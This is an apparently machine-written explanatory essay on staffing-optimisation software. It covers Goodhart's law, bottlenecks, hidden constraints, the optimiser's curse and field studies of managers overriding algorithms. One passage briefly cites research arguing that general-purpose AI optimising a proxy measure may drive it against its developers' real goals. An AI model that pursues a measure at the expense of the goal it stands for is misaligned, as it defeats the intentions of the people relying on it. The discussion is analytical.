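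McKean explains that such a calculation leaves out what a worker would have produced elsewhere, which is easy to overlook when the loss falls on another department. He thought this oversight seldom mattered in private firms, because departments can see from market prices what their resources are worth. That is reasonable for delivery trucks, which a firm can sell, but there is no market price for having a trained worker at site B rather than site A on a particular morning.

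Eliyahu Goldratt approached the same problem through bottlenecks, the steps that limit what a whole system can produce. He called them "constraints", and his theory was first applied to production scheduling, according to Blackstone's *Theory of constraints* (2001). It became widely known through *The Goal*, a novel about a struggling plant manager. ISM's *Broad and Valuable, But Not Always Applicable, Ideas in 'The Goal'* (2025) draws from the novel the lesson that firms should not spend time and money on local optimums while a bottleneck limits output. With 14 workers at A and 6 at B, the bottleneck is B, so a fifteenth worker at A would raise the software's score by 10 without increasing sales.

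The bottleneck can also move. ACCA, an accountancy body, explains in its study material that relieving one bottleneck may make another machine the limit, and that the final limit is likely to be market demand. With 12 workers at B, the bottleneck is A. If customers buy only 60 finished goods an hour, 6 people at A and 8 at B are enough, and the other six add nothing to sales wherever they work. Always favouring site B would therefore be a poor rule too.

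### When a good measure becomes a target

A firm could have had good reasons for choosing units handled as its objective. Suppose its managers had always split their staff between A and B in the ratio 9 to 11. With 20 workers, the sites would handle 178 units and finish 88 goods. With 40, they would handle 356 and finish 176. In years of records, the two figures would rise and fall together. Once the software starts to change the split, they no longer do.

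This is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. Strathern later argued more generally that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people aim at it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risks, gives a more careful version. A positive correlation between a measure and a goal does not establish that maximising the measure will maximise the goal. Not every such measure becomes harmful, since the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

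Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more pessimistically in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, under strong optimisation, the measure and the goal will plausibly come to move in opposite directions by default, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Their argument concerns general-purpose AI, whose developers cannot fully write down what they want. In the two-site example, the turning point is easy to find for anyone who knows both sites' rates, but a planner at A who knows only A's rate cannot find it. From the bottom of the table upwards, units handled and finished goods both rise until the plan reaches 9 and 11. After that, every 2 extra units handled come with 8 fewer finished goods.

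People respond to bad targets, just as software does. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, Kerr (1995) describes an insurer that measured the accuracy of its claim payments by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the insurer paid too little but often kept quiet when it paid too much, so new employees soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr partly blames managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards. These may work for highly predictable tasks, but in other work they tend to displace the real goal.

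Kerr's argument gives a reason to doubt that a human check would help. If A's manager earns a bonus for parts made per hour, the person best placed to object to a plan that gives A 14 workers has a financial reason to accept it.

Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward system that looks foolish may be sensible. The two-site firm might want site A to build up stock for a busy season while site B fills today's orders. That would justify some spare parts, but it would also be a reason to plan openly for both goals, which counting units handled doesn't do.

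### A field experiment on Timee

*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) compares two objectives on a live platform, Timee, which is Japan's largest for spot work (single shifts lasting from an hour to a day). Two of its six authors work at Timee. Employers keep a template for each recurring job, such as washing dishes at a particular restaurant, and post shifts from it. Workers who mark a template as a favourite are notified when a shift is posted from it, and they get the shift if they apply before the places run out.

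Timee's standard recommender shows each worker the 16 templates they are most likely to mark as a favourite. But a favourite is useful only if it leads to a shift, and employers may post few shifts from popular templates. Workers then collect favourites that seldom lead to work, while employers with many open places get too little attention. Sekiya and colleagues compare this to an online shop promoting items that are often out of stock.

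Their alternative keeps a score for each template's need for workers. After each round, the score rises by

50 × (places posted) + 125 × (places still unfilled)

and falls according to how often the software has shown the template. Templates with higher scores remain eligible for more of the 16 positions. Among the eligible templates, the software still picks the one the worker is most likely to favour, so it goes on using predicted preference but no longer uses it alone.

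The team first tested the method in a simulated market based on data from Hokkaido. The share of job-seeking workers who found a shift in each round rose from 57.6 to 70.0 per cent, and the share of places filled rose from 67.4 to 82.2 per cent. A simple cap on how many workers could see each template produced about half of the improvement in job-finding. But templates with many places gained most and those with few did comparatively badly, so small employers may lose out when the objective is to improve the market as a whole.

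For the live test, the researchers randomly assigned the new recommender to one of two neighbouring rural prefectures. Aomori used it from January 12 to February 11, 2026, while Iwate kept the standard one. The table shows how much more each outcome changed in Aomori than in Iwate, compared with the ten days before the switch.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Matches per day | +9.0 | 4.4 |
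| New favourites per day | −40.5 | 52.0 |
| Workers who saw each recommended template | +0.57 | 0.25 |
| Share of posted places filled (percentage points) | −0.2 | 0.7 |

Only the effects on matches and on workers per template are statistically distinguishable from zero. Favourites did not clearly fall, which is surprising because the standard recommender is designed to earn favourites and the new one partly gives up that goal. Each recommendation was slightly more likely to earn a favourite under the new system, perhaps because workers saw the same templates less often.

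The flat fill rate is harder to interpret. Sekiya and colleagues point out that employers in both prefectures were already filling 84 to 85 per cent of their places, and that workers' lists of favourites take longer than a month to change. Alternatively, employers in Aomori may have posted more shifts, which would raise matches under either recommender and leave the fill rate unchanged. With only one prefecture on each side, such a local change could be mistaken for an effect of the software. Timee also keeps the baseline number of matches confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether nine more a day is a large gain. The experiment modestly supports the simulation, but the 70 per cent figure remains a simulated result.

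### Can a better objective replace human correction?

Nobody at Timee reviewed recommendations one by one. The researchers changed what the software was looking for. The same remedy would seem to suit the two-site firm: if the objective is wrong, correct it once, instead of relying on a busy shift manager to correct the plan every morning. With f as the number of finished goods per hour, the new program is:

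maximise f, subject to f ≤ 10a, f ≤ 8b, a + b = 20 and b ≥ 6.

The software now recommends 9 and 11. The fix takes a few lines, works on every shift, and is more reliable than counting on a manager to notice the pile of parts and move exactly five people. For a firm that sells only finished goods, the argument for a better objective is correct.

It gets harder when the firm has more than one goal. Suppose the firm can also sell loose parts as spares. Moving a worker from A to B now gives up 18 spares in exchange for 8 finished goods. If one finished good is worth v spares, the move pays when

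8v > 18, or v > 2.25.

The number of units handled counts each finished good twice, once as a part at A and again at B, and each spare once. Maximising it is therefore the same as setting v at 2, which values a finished good at twice a spare. Perhaps nobody at the firm ever discussed that value. Increasing v from 2 to 2.5 raises the recommended headcount at B from 6 to 11. No value of v makes an intermediate plan the single best one, because the first six plans in the table tie at exactly 2.25. A manager who needs at least 50 spares an hour has to enter that as a constraint, and the software then recommends 12 people at A and 8 at B.

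Multi-objective optimisation lets a firm see its options before it decides how much of one objective to give up for another. The software looks for the Pareto frontier, the set of plans where improving one objective would make another worse. For spares and finished goods, the first six plans in the table are on the frontier. The plan with 8 and 12 is not, because the plan with 9 and 11 gives more spares and more finished goods.

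Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being*, apply this approach to financial analysts who investigate errors in trading data. Their aims include completing the most urgent tasks and giving analysts a fair share of rewarding work and tasks they prefer. The method can explore the trade-offs without fixed weights for each aim, and a manager can adjust the suggested allocation. The results come from simulated data modelled on a large asset manager, so they don't show whether real analysts would be happier.

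A manager who sees six efficient plans on a frontier knows what each one gives up but still has to decide how many spares a finished good is worth, and two managers may decide differently. Hitch listed among analysts' bad habits trying several criteria and then "letting a commander compromise" among the results. He later warned analysts, in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960), against hoping that some outside authority would supply their objectives. Somebody in the firm has to set the weights, and the firm cannot use mathematics to decide who should have that responsibility.

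### Pricing a shared worker

Multi-site planning also needs a way to compare the value of the same worker at different sites. If the firm sells only finished goods, each one takes 1/10 of a worker-hour at A and 1/8 at B, or 0.225 in total. If workers could divide their time freely, 20 of them would finish 20 ÷ 0.225 = 88.9 goods an hour, and one more worker would add

1 ÷ 0.225 = 4.4 finished goods an hour.

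This is the worker's shadow price, which is how much the objective would improve with one more unit of a scarce resource. When workers must stay at one site for the whole shift, the gains are less regular. A twenty-first worker adds 2 goods an hour, and a twenty-second adds 6.

Shadow prices also show what was wrong with counting units. At the best plan, a part is worth 0.44 of a finished good, and B's work on it is worth the remaining 0.56. A worker then contributes about 4.4 finished goods at either site (10 × 0.44 at A, 8 × 0.56 at B), so moving anyone would gain nothing. Counting units values the part and B's work at 1 each, so a worker counts for 10 at A and 8 at B however many parts are waiting.

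Head office could charge each site the shadow price for every worker-hour it uses. McKean describes a similar arrangement in the American armed forces, which sold clothing and printing to military units instead of giving them away, so that the units would consider the cost. He also warns that this arrangement could backfire if soldiers had to buy their rifles and grenades out of the clothing allowance too. An internal price helps only if it leads the buyer to choose what the whole organisation needs.

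Sites can coordinate through prices without pooling all their data. In *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, Dantzig and Wolfe split a large planning problem into separate programs with a coordinating program above them. In each cycle, the coordinating program gives each separate program a new objective, and each returns the best plan for it. Site B could send only proposed plans and keep its detailed roster private. The price alone would not settle the headcounts, because a worker is worth 4.4 at either site and neither site has a reason to request exactly 9 or 11. The coordinating program would have to choose the split.

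The sites may still report inaccurate figures. They may use incompatible systems or belong to different contractors, and a manager whose bonus depends on A's output gains by exaggerating A's needs. Suppose B has many newcomers and finishes 7 goods per worker-hour, but the coordinating program still uses 8. It recommends 9 workers at A and 11 at B, which yields 77 finished goods an hour, when 8 at A and 12 at B would yield 80. If a breakdown cuts B's rate to 4, the recommended plan yields 44 goods an hour, while the best plan, with 6 at A and 14 at B, yields 56. Limits missing from every site's data could add to these losses of 3 and 12 goods an hour, but both are smaller than the 40 an hour the firm lost by pursuing the wrong objective.

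## Which limits does the software not see?

Suppose the two-site firm has corrected its objective, and the software now recommends 9 workers at A and 11 at B, with a predicted output of 88 finished goods an hour. But B's machines require a certificate that only 10 of the 20 workers hold. Those 10 can finish 8 goods each an hour, so output cannot exceed 80. If the planner follows the recommendation, the eleventh worker at B cannot operate the machines, and 10 of the 90 parts A makes each hour pile up.

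The certificate is a hidden constraint, a real limit that is missing from the software's data or model. It caused no trouble under the old objective because the software sent only 6 people to B. A firm that fixes a bad objective may therefore run into limits that its earlier plans never reached.

Without the certificate records, the software also cannot calculate how much another certified worker would add. An eleventh would raise output from 80 to 88, but a twelfth would add nothing more because A would no longer make enough parts. The software puts the value of both at zero.

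### Why limits go missing

Researchers began to document such gaps in factories in the 1980s. In *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory* (1988), McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott used a preliminary field study to argue that the theory fits only fundamentally static situations. Real job shops, where each order takes its own route through the machines, kept changing while the schedule was in use.

Some limits are never recorded, so the software can't account for them. McKay spent two six-month periods observing factory schedulers. One scheduler kept a worker with an alcohol problem away from critical jobs. In another case, a crew's attitude during training determined where a job went in the schedule, but it mattered only for that job, on one shift of one day. Knowledge of who works well together, or which machine needs an experienced operator, also goes unrecorded.

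Official records can also mislead. MacCarthy (2006), in *Organizational, systems and human issues in production planning, scheduling and control*, summarises McKay's study of a circuit-board plant, where office politics led the scheduler to keep several schedules at once, including one for the rest of the company to see and another that was realistic. A recommender that took its data from the schedule shown to the company would plan around limits that nobody on the shop floor followed.

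Other limits are in the data, but too coarsely. Suppose three of B's ten certified workers passed the test last week and finish 5 goods an hour instead of 8. Output is then

7 × 8 + 3 × 5 = 71 goods an hour,

although the certificate field says "yes" for all ten. Kessler, Antons and Arlinghaus (2024), in *Designing Hybrid Intelligence*, describe a similar mistake in factories, a forecast for the whole plant based on the output of one type of machine. Their evidence is a literature review and interviews with six experts, so it shows how the error arises and not how common it is.

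Some problems become known only after the plan is finished, such as an absence or a late truck. Azani and colleagues give the example of a supplier who fails to deliver, which planning systems cannot take into account in time. Schedulers spend much of their working day finding out about such problems. MacCarthy describes a study by Jackson and colleagues, who observed schedulers in several industries and found that they spent little time producing schedules. An information system had usually produced the schedule already. The schedulers gathered news from the shop floor and suppliers, worked out which of it mattered, and tried to get the plan carried out. MacCarthy also summarises a study of a production manager in a lingerie factory, who spent a significant part of his time gathering information and solving problems.

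The last group of limits lies beyond the planning horizon, the period that the software plans for. Wiers studied four schedulers at a truck manufacturer and found that some of their actions helped in the short term but did harm later. Fatigue, staff turnover and training can all have delayed effects. Suppose a certified worker at B spends a week teaching someone from A. During that week, B has nine people producing and loses 8 goods an hour. Afterwards the firm has an eleventh certified worker and gains 8 goods an hour, which makes up the lost output after one more week. Software that plans one day at a time includes the loss but not the gain, so it will never recommend the training.

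Most of these field studies observed one or a few schedulers, most of whom were sequencing jobs on machines, not assigning workers to sites. The studies show that schedulers use facts missing from their software, but do not measure how much those facts add to output.

The software may also enforce limits that aren't real. *Production Scheduling Theory*, which draws on consulting work in Australasia, reports that capacity is seldom fixed and that managers often negotiate for enough of it to make scheduling fairly easy. The two-site program fixes the number of workers at 20, but a manager might borrow two people from a neighbouring site with a phone call. Managers can therefore use private information to tell that a plan is impossible or that a better one is available.

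### How an optimiser finds the gaps

Removing a constraint can only improve a plan on paper. Let W be the set of plans that respect every real limit, and let P be the larger set that remains when someone leaves a limit out. Every plan in W is also in P, so if the software is maximising,

best score in P ≥ best score in W.

In the two-site firm, the two scores are 88 and 80. Sometimes the best plan in P also respects the missing limit, and the omission does no harm. Otherwise, the software shows a higher score than the firm can achieve.

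A person planning by hand might never discover this gap, because habit would keep them near the headcounts that worked last month. An optimiser compares every split of the 20 workers, and it will recommend one that breaks the missing limit if that split scores higher than the rest. The more thoroughly it searches, the more reliably it finds such a split.

A missing limit can make the planned output too high, but never too low. The firm will see B miss its target day after day, and may conclude that the people at B are slow.

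Optimisation also removes slack that had protected the site against limits nobody wrote down. The example of a day with three overlapping shifts needed at least 12 people. Since 12 is the minimum, losing any one of them leaves some part of the day short. If each person has an independent 4 per cent chance of being absent, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.96¹² = 0.39.

The cheapest roster would fail on about two days in five. Because the software assumes that everyone turns up, a manager who always adds a thirteenth person looks wasteful. MacCarthy notes that practical planners have to assume fixed conditions but keep something in reserve, such as spare plant capacity or a fallback schedule. Firms can build that reserve into the software, but someone has to decide how large it should be.

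### The optimiser's curse

The plan that looks best is likely to disappoint even when no constraint is missing. Suppose a firm with plenty of certified workers compares ten rosters, each of which would really finish 80 goods an hour. The software's estimate for each roster contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation, s, of 5 goods. Each estimate is right on average. But the software picks the highest of the ten, which is usually one whose error happens to be large and positive. On average, the chosen roster looks better than it is by

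1.54 × s = 7.7 goods an hour.

The screen shows 87.7, and the shift produces 80.

Smith and Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, called this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It grows with the number of plans, but more and more slowly. The average overestimate is 0.56s with two equally good plans, 0.85s with three and 1.54s with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 2s for 30.

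Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average overestimate is never negative. The proof compares the chosen plan, C, with the plan that is really best, T. C's estimate is at least as high as T's, because the software chose C, and C's true value is no higher than T's. C's overestimate, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as T's, which averages zero.

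Equally good plans are the worst case, because no amount of information could show that one is better. When some plans are clearly better, the software is more likely to pick the best one on its merits. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper overstated this improvement because of an error in their simulation. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted them to the error, and they published new figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The table shows the corrected results for three plans whose true values are evenly spaced.

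| Gap between one plan and the next | Average overestimate | Chance of choosing the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85s | 33% |
| 1s | 0.54s | 73% |
| 2s | 0.21s | 92% |
| 3s | 0.07s | 98% |

The original paper had put the overestimate at a gap of 1s at only 0.22s.

Staffing plans also share many of their errors, which reduces the curse. If the labour standard for B is too optimistic, all ten rosters look too good and none gains an advantage. An optimiser may compare thousands of rosters, but most differ by only one or two people, so their errors are largely the same. The figure of 1.54s is therefore probably too high for ten similar rosters and more realistic for ten quite different ones, each with its own untested assumptions.

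Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the firm already knew. In the simplest case, where true values and errors are both normally distributed,

corrected estimate = m + t² ÷ (t² + s²) × (estimate − m).

Here m is the average real output of comparable rosters, and t is the standard deviation of those outputs. If m = 80 and t = 5, a novel roster with an estimate of 88 and s = 10 has a corrected estimate of 81.6, while a familiar roster with an estimate of 86 and s = 3 has a corrected estimate of 84.4. The familiar roster is therefore the better choice. If both estimates were equally uncertain, the correction would lower them but not change their ranking.

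Ben-Haim objects that the planner has to get these probabilities from somewhere, and a new site or product has no history. He suggests asking how wrong the estimates could be before the plan misses a required result. If the firm needs r goods an hour, it picks the plan with the largest value of

(estimate − r) ÷ s.

If a site can accept r = 80, the novel roster scores 0.8 and the familiar one 2, so this method also favours the safer, familiar roster. If the site needs r = 85.5, the scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so the method favours the novel roster despite its greater risk.

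Neither method solves the problem of hidden constraints, because both are designed for estimates that are as likely to be too low as too high, and a missing certificate limit always raises the estimate. The correction helps only to the extent that past results already reflect the limit.

### Reacting to noise

Recommenders that revise the plan during a shift can respond to random variation as if demand had changed. Suppose parcels arrive at random, averaging 30 every three minutes, and one worker handles 5 in that time, so average demand requires six workers. The number of parcels in each interval follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random arrivals, with a standard deviation of the square root of 30, or about 5.5 parcels.

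If the software sets the headcount from the latest count, it recommends five workers after an interval with 24 parcels (24 ÷ 5 = 4.8) and eight after one with 36 (36 ÷ 5 = 7.2). Even when demand is constant, about 31 per cent of intervals are at least that far from the mean of 30, and the software would recommend six workers only about a third of the time.

In this example, the latest count does not help predict the next one. If a manager cuts the crew to five after a quiet interval, the crew can handle 25 parcels, but the next interval will bring more than that about 79 per cent of the time. A steady crew of seven would do better because it can handle 35 parcels, which leaves some capacity to clear the backlog from busy intervals.

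Moving people also takes time. If the walk between two stations takes two minutes, a worker who goes to help and then returns spends four minutes walking, long enough to handle almost seven parcels. The objective should include this loss, for example as a penalty for every move, so that the software recommends a move only when the expected gain exceeds the loss. A program without the penalty treats workers as if they could change places instantly, so the time needed to move is another hidden constraint.

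Damping means responding to only part of each new signal. A common method keeps a smoothed count and updates it after every interval:

new smoothed count = old smoothed count + 0.2 × (latest count − old smoothed count).

An interval with 36 parcels now raises the smoothed count from 30 to only 31.2. Over many intervals, the standard deviation falls from 5.5 parcels to 1.8. The smoothed count will still drift above and below 30, so the site also needs a rule against moving someone for a tiny difference.

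Damping delays the response to real changes in demand. If demand really jumps to 40 parcels, the site needs eight workers straight away, but the smoothed count typically takes four intervals, or 12 minutes, to rise enough for the software to recommend eight. A manager who has just watched three full trailers pull into the yard doesn't need to wait that long, but one whose only evidence is a bad three minutes should probably leave people where they are.

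Planners have long known about this problem at larger scales. MacCarthy lists "system nervousness" among the well-known weaknesses of software that plans materials and production. It accompanies high stocks and unpredictable plans.

People overreact too, so a firm would gain little by replacing a program that overreacts with a manager who does the same. Bendul and Zahner report that at the steel producer whose planners kept stretching their lead times, one planner set an order's lead time at twice the reasonable value because he had just seen an unusually low delivery figure for the previous day. Planners there also credited their latest changes when deliveries improved, although they knew that a change took four weeks to show up in the results.

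### What better data could capture

The certificate is the easiest limit to add. The firm presumably has a list of who holds one, and adding the constraint b ≤ 10 to the program lowers the projected output to 80. Adding it once would save a planner from correcting the same omission by hand every morning.

More detailed skill data would also help, but they are harder to interpret. Kessler and colleagues point out that a supplier whose goods get more inspections will show more defects, even if its quality is no worse. Workers' records can mislead similarly. If a supervisor gives the awkward orders to the best packer, that packer's rate falls, and the software may rank the packer below a newcomer who gets easy orders. The extra detail helps only if the records also show what kind of work each person was doing.

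The firm can shorten the delay in receiving late news. A clock-in system can report an absence at 6:00, and a tracking device can show that a truck is two hours away. The planner still wouldn't have had this information the evening before, so the site needs some slack or someone who can change the plan. To address limits beyond the planning horizon, the firm needs to extend the horizon or assign an explicit value to things such as training hours and rest. The value of the eleventh certificate was easy to calculate because the example supplied the gain. For turnover, the firm would have to estimate how many people will resign over a harsh roster, and it may not know the actual number for a year.

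McKay estimated that a large part of the extra information schedulers used could in principle go into a program, but that roughly 30 per cent could not easily or legally be added. The figure comes from a 1992 case study, and nobody should apply it unchanged to a modern warehouse. Sensors and cheaper computing have probably reduced the share that is technically hard to add. A language-model interface might reduce it further by letting a manager type "the new crew isn't ready for the big order" instead of asking for a new database field. The manager would still have to notice that the fact mattered and think to type it.

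Technology helps less with the legal limits. Software could easily record that a worker has an alcohol problem, but doing so could expose the firm to lawsuits, and the worker would have good reason to object. It is also risky for the scheduler to act on a private belief about the worker, who may never learn why the important jobs go to someone else and cannot correct the belief if it is wrong.

MacCarthy doubts that planners can specify every possible constraint when they make a schedule, and adds that trying to could make the problem enormously harder to compute. A fact that matters only once, for one job on one shift, may take more effort to encode than it saves. Often the only practical way to use such a fact is for a manager to change the plan, provided that the manager can tell a real limit from a hunch.

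## Do managers' overrides make plans better or worse?

Managers' overrides have improved results in some field studies and worsened them in others. In two trials with buyers of car parts, overrides lowered profit by 5.77 per cent in one and raised it by 4.92 per cent in the other. Overrides have mostly helped where the software had little past data or left out a real cost, and mostly hurt on routine decisions or when managers had reasons to protect something other than the firm's results. Most of this evidence concerns stock, prices and packing, and little of it comes from staffing.

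### Changing a shop's labour schedule

The study closest to production staffing comes from retail. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) examines how shop managers can raise labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules labour. The work is also the first chapter of Kwon's 2024 dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, and a 2026 version is titled *Human-algorithm interactions in labor scheduling decisions*. It supports some overriding of schedules, but the fact that managers can raise productivity this way doesn't imply that their overrides usually do.

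Productivity is also an incomplete test of a plan. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 items a day with ten people and 950 with nine. A manager who removes the tenth person raises sales per person from 100 to about 106, but the firm loses 50 sales. Whether the firm comes out ahead depends on the margin on those items and the day's wages saved, and sales per person includes neither.

In another chapter of the dissertation, Kwon and Raman argue that inconsistent schedules may help managers match staff to demand, but can also make workers late or absent more often. Managers may know this about their staff, while a scheduling tool may not account for it. A manager who overrides a recommendation to keep someone on their usual Tuesday morning may be accepting a slightly worse fit on paper because the person is more likely to turn up. In the earlier example of a 12-person roster with no slack, a 4 per cent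 chance of absence left the site short on about two days in five. If irregular hours raised that chance to 6 per cent, the site would be short on more than half of all days.

### Two trials with car-parts buyers

In 2020, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha reported a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer let its merchants, the buyers responsible for its products, override the decisions of a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average. They raised profit on products whose sales were still growing but lowered it on mature and declining ones.

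One would expect this pattern if private information makes overrides useful. A buyer who talks to suppliers may have a good idea of how a new part will sell despite its short sales history, but has little to add to years of records on an old part. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) concludes that firms should collect what buyers know and let the algorithm allocate stock.

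*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a similar, later trial at a large spare-parts chain, where merchants could change the forecast inputs to the inventory algorithm. This raised profit by 4.92 per cent on average, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers from *Management Science*. The benefits were largest for products that had high margins, had less historical data or came from large suppliers.

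In staffing, the same distinction would apply between changing the forecast and changing the headcount. If the manager of the packing warehouse raises tomorrow's forecast from 1,200 units to 1,400, the software calculates 46.7 person-hours and recommends six people, still accounting for every certificate and rest period in its data. If the manager instead changes the recommended headcount from five to eight, the manager replaces both the software's forecast and its arithmetic, and can get the headcount wrong even with a good hunch about demand.

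The two trials do not prove that changing inputs is better than changing outputs, because neither compared the two directly. The products, merchants and software may also have differed between the trials. Both trials show more clearly that people add value where records are limited.

The later trial also showed that forecast accuracy alone is not enough to measure success. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a shift needs six people and a 70 per cent chance that it needs five. An idle person wastes 8 worker-hours, and a missing one causes delays equivalent to 40 lost worker-hours. Rostering five loses 0.3 × 40 = 12 hours on average, while rostering six loses 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. A manager who always adds the sixth person will be wrong about the headcount seven times in ten but still lose fewer hours on average, unless the software already accounts for the losses from delay.

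### Packers who choose a bigger box

Packers in Alibaba's warehouses receive instructions from an algorithm on which items to put in which box and in what order. The algorithm is designed to leave little empty space in the boxes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and that these departures increased packing time.

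Sun and colleagues proposed two explanations. In an "information deviation", the worker has a better solution because of information the algorithm lacks. In a "complexity deviation", the worker avoids an instruction that is hard to carry out. For example, the algorithm may choose a small box that holds eleven items only if the packer turns each one the right way. A larger box uses more cardboard but is easier to pack.

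Packing times alone are not enough to measure how much harm the overrides did, because the packages that workers repack may be awkward ones that would have taken longer anyway. Sun and colleagues got better evidence from a follow-up experiment, in which they randomly assigned orders to the original algorithm or a new version that allowed for workers' likely deviations. Among the packages the new version targeted, workers moved 23.8 per cent to a larger box, compared with 29.5 per cent under the original, and average packing time was 4.5 per cent lower.

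Alibaba gained by treating the override as a sign of a bad instruction. Forbidding larger boxes would have raised compliance without making the small box any easier to pack. In staffing, a manager might similarly keep refusing to send one person to a distant loading dock. If the manager refuses because the job needs two people, the firm should correct the model.

### Markdowns at Zara

Managers at the fashion retailer Zara often didn't follow their software's price recommendations, though they seemed to have good reason to. In *Believing in Analytics* (2023), Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied Zara's clearance sales, in which each country's manager cuts prices week by week. The software recommended prices that would maximise revenue, and managers' pay rose with revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software had increased clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent.

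The table shows what managers did with the recommended prices in the winter sale of 2010.

| Who owned the shops | Kept the price | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Franchise companies | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

The median recommendation was to leave the price alone, while the median choice by managers was a cut of 19.9 per cent. Before the software arrived, managers had cut prices when stock looked likely to outlast the sale, or to merge two categories so that they had fewer prices to set. Managers kept these habits after it arrived. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week that the stock would last was associated with a 2.3 per cent rise in the probability that managers deviated from the recommendation and a 10.8 per cent rise in the size of the deviation.

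Each extra price that managers of Zara's own shops had to set went with a 6.8 per cent rise in the probability that they would deviate from the software's recommendations. Franchise managers with more prices to set showed a weak tendency to follow the software more often. A heavier workload can therefore lead people either to fall back on an old rule of thumb or to rely more on the software.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca explain why Zara's managers deviated from the software's price recommendations, but they do not measure the revenue each rejected recommendation would have earned, because nobody sold the same clothes at both prices. They argue that no difference in the managers' costs or incentives justified the deviations. Managers could see unsold stock in the shops and prominently on the screen, while the revenue from waiting to cut prices was only a forecast. Zara later displayed the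 revenue figure that the software was maximising, but this had no significant effect by itself. When Zara added a reference point to help managers interpret the figure, franchise managers' adherence to the recommendations rose by 9.5 percentage points.

In staffing, a queue at one station is as visible as unsold stock, while the work lost by moving someone there is not.

### When an override corrects the objective

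Supermarket managers also change what their software recommends, sometimes for good reasons. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) examined 19,417 item-store combinations across five shops of one chain. Managers consistently moved recommended orders from peak days to quieter ones. This spread out the work of unpacking and shelving, which the ordering system did not account for. The changes were errors by the system's own objective, but they made sense for a shop with limited staff.

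*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes similar overrides but attributes them to behavioural biases. Managers in that field experiment postponed orders when the software recommended them, rushed to order when it recommended nothing, and inflated the recommended quantities. A log of order dates would look much the same under either explanation. To tell which applies, a firm has to ask why the manager made the change and whether the objective already accounts for that reason.

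Pressure and incentives can also lead well-informed managers to make bad overrides. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high, but did harm when stakeholder pressure or misaligned incentives influenced them. For example, the site manager who knows best how many people the site needs may still ask for two more, because the manager is responsible for late orders but doesn't pay the wages.

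Harmful overrides are sometimes predictable. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran a field experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries, in which people proposed price changes. They used an algorithmic measure to identify proposals predicted to do worse than others, then blocked some of them at random. Blocking improved results on average. The experiment covered only proposals that looked weak, so it did not measure the value of the rest.

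The effect of overrides may also depend on how far ahead the forecast is made. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, treat uncertainty and time horizon as the two critical influences on accuracy. Their retail field experiment covered about 1,888 products and compared automation, "adjustable automation" and augmentation, which differ in the role people play. On this view, a firm cannot use managers' effect on tomorrow's roster to decide whether they should adjust next quarter's hiring plan.

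### Splitting the difference

If overrides help on some days and hurt on others, managers need to be able to tell those days apart. But people often average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have information it lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) call this naive advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

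Suppose the software recommends five people each day, and the manager always schedules halfway between that number and their own estimate. On Monday, the manager has seen the trailers in the yard and correctly concludes that the work needs nine people. They schedule seven, so the site is two short. On Tuesday, nothing unusual has happened, but the manager has a hunch that the work needs seven. They schedule six, and one person stands idle because five were enough. The manager gave the software too much weight on Monday and too little on Tuesday.

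The harm from this habit is easy to calculate if both sets of errors average zero and are independent. In this example, the software's error has a standard deviation of 1 person on an ordinary day and 4 on a disrupted day, when the software lacks some important fact. The manager's error has a standard deviation of 2 on both kinds of day, and one day in ten is disrupted. The table shows the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight.

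| Method | Ordinary day | Disrupted day | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1.00 | 16.00 | 2.50 |
| Manager alone | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Average of the two, every day | 1.25 | 5.00 | 1.63 |
| Software on ordinary days, manager on disrupted ones | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.30 |
| Best weights for each kind of day | 0.80 | 3.20 | 1.04 |

The best weight on the manager's view is

(software's error variance) ÷ (software's error variance + manager's error variance),

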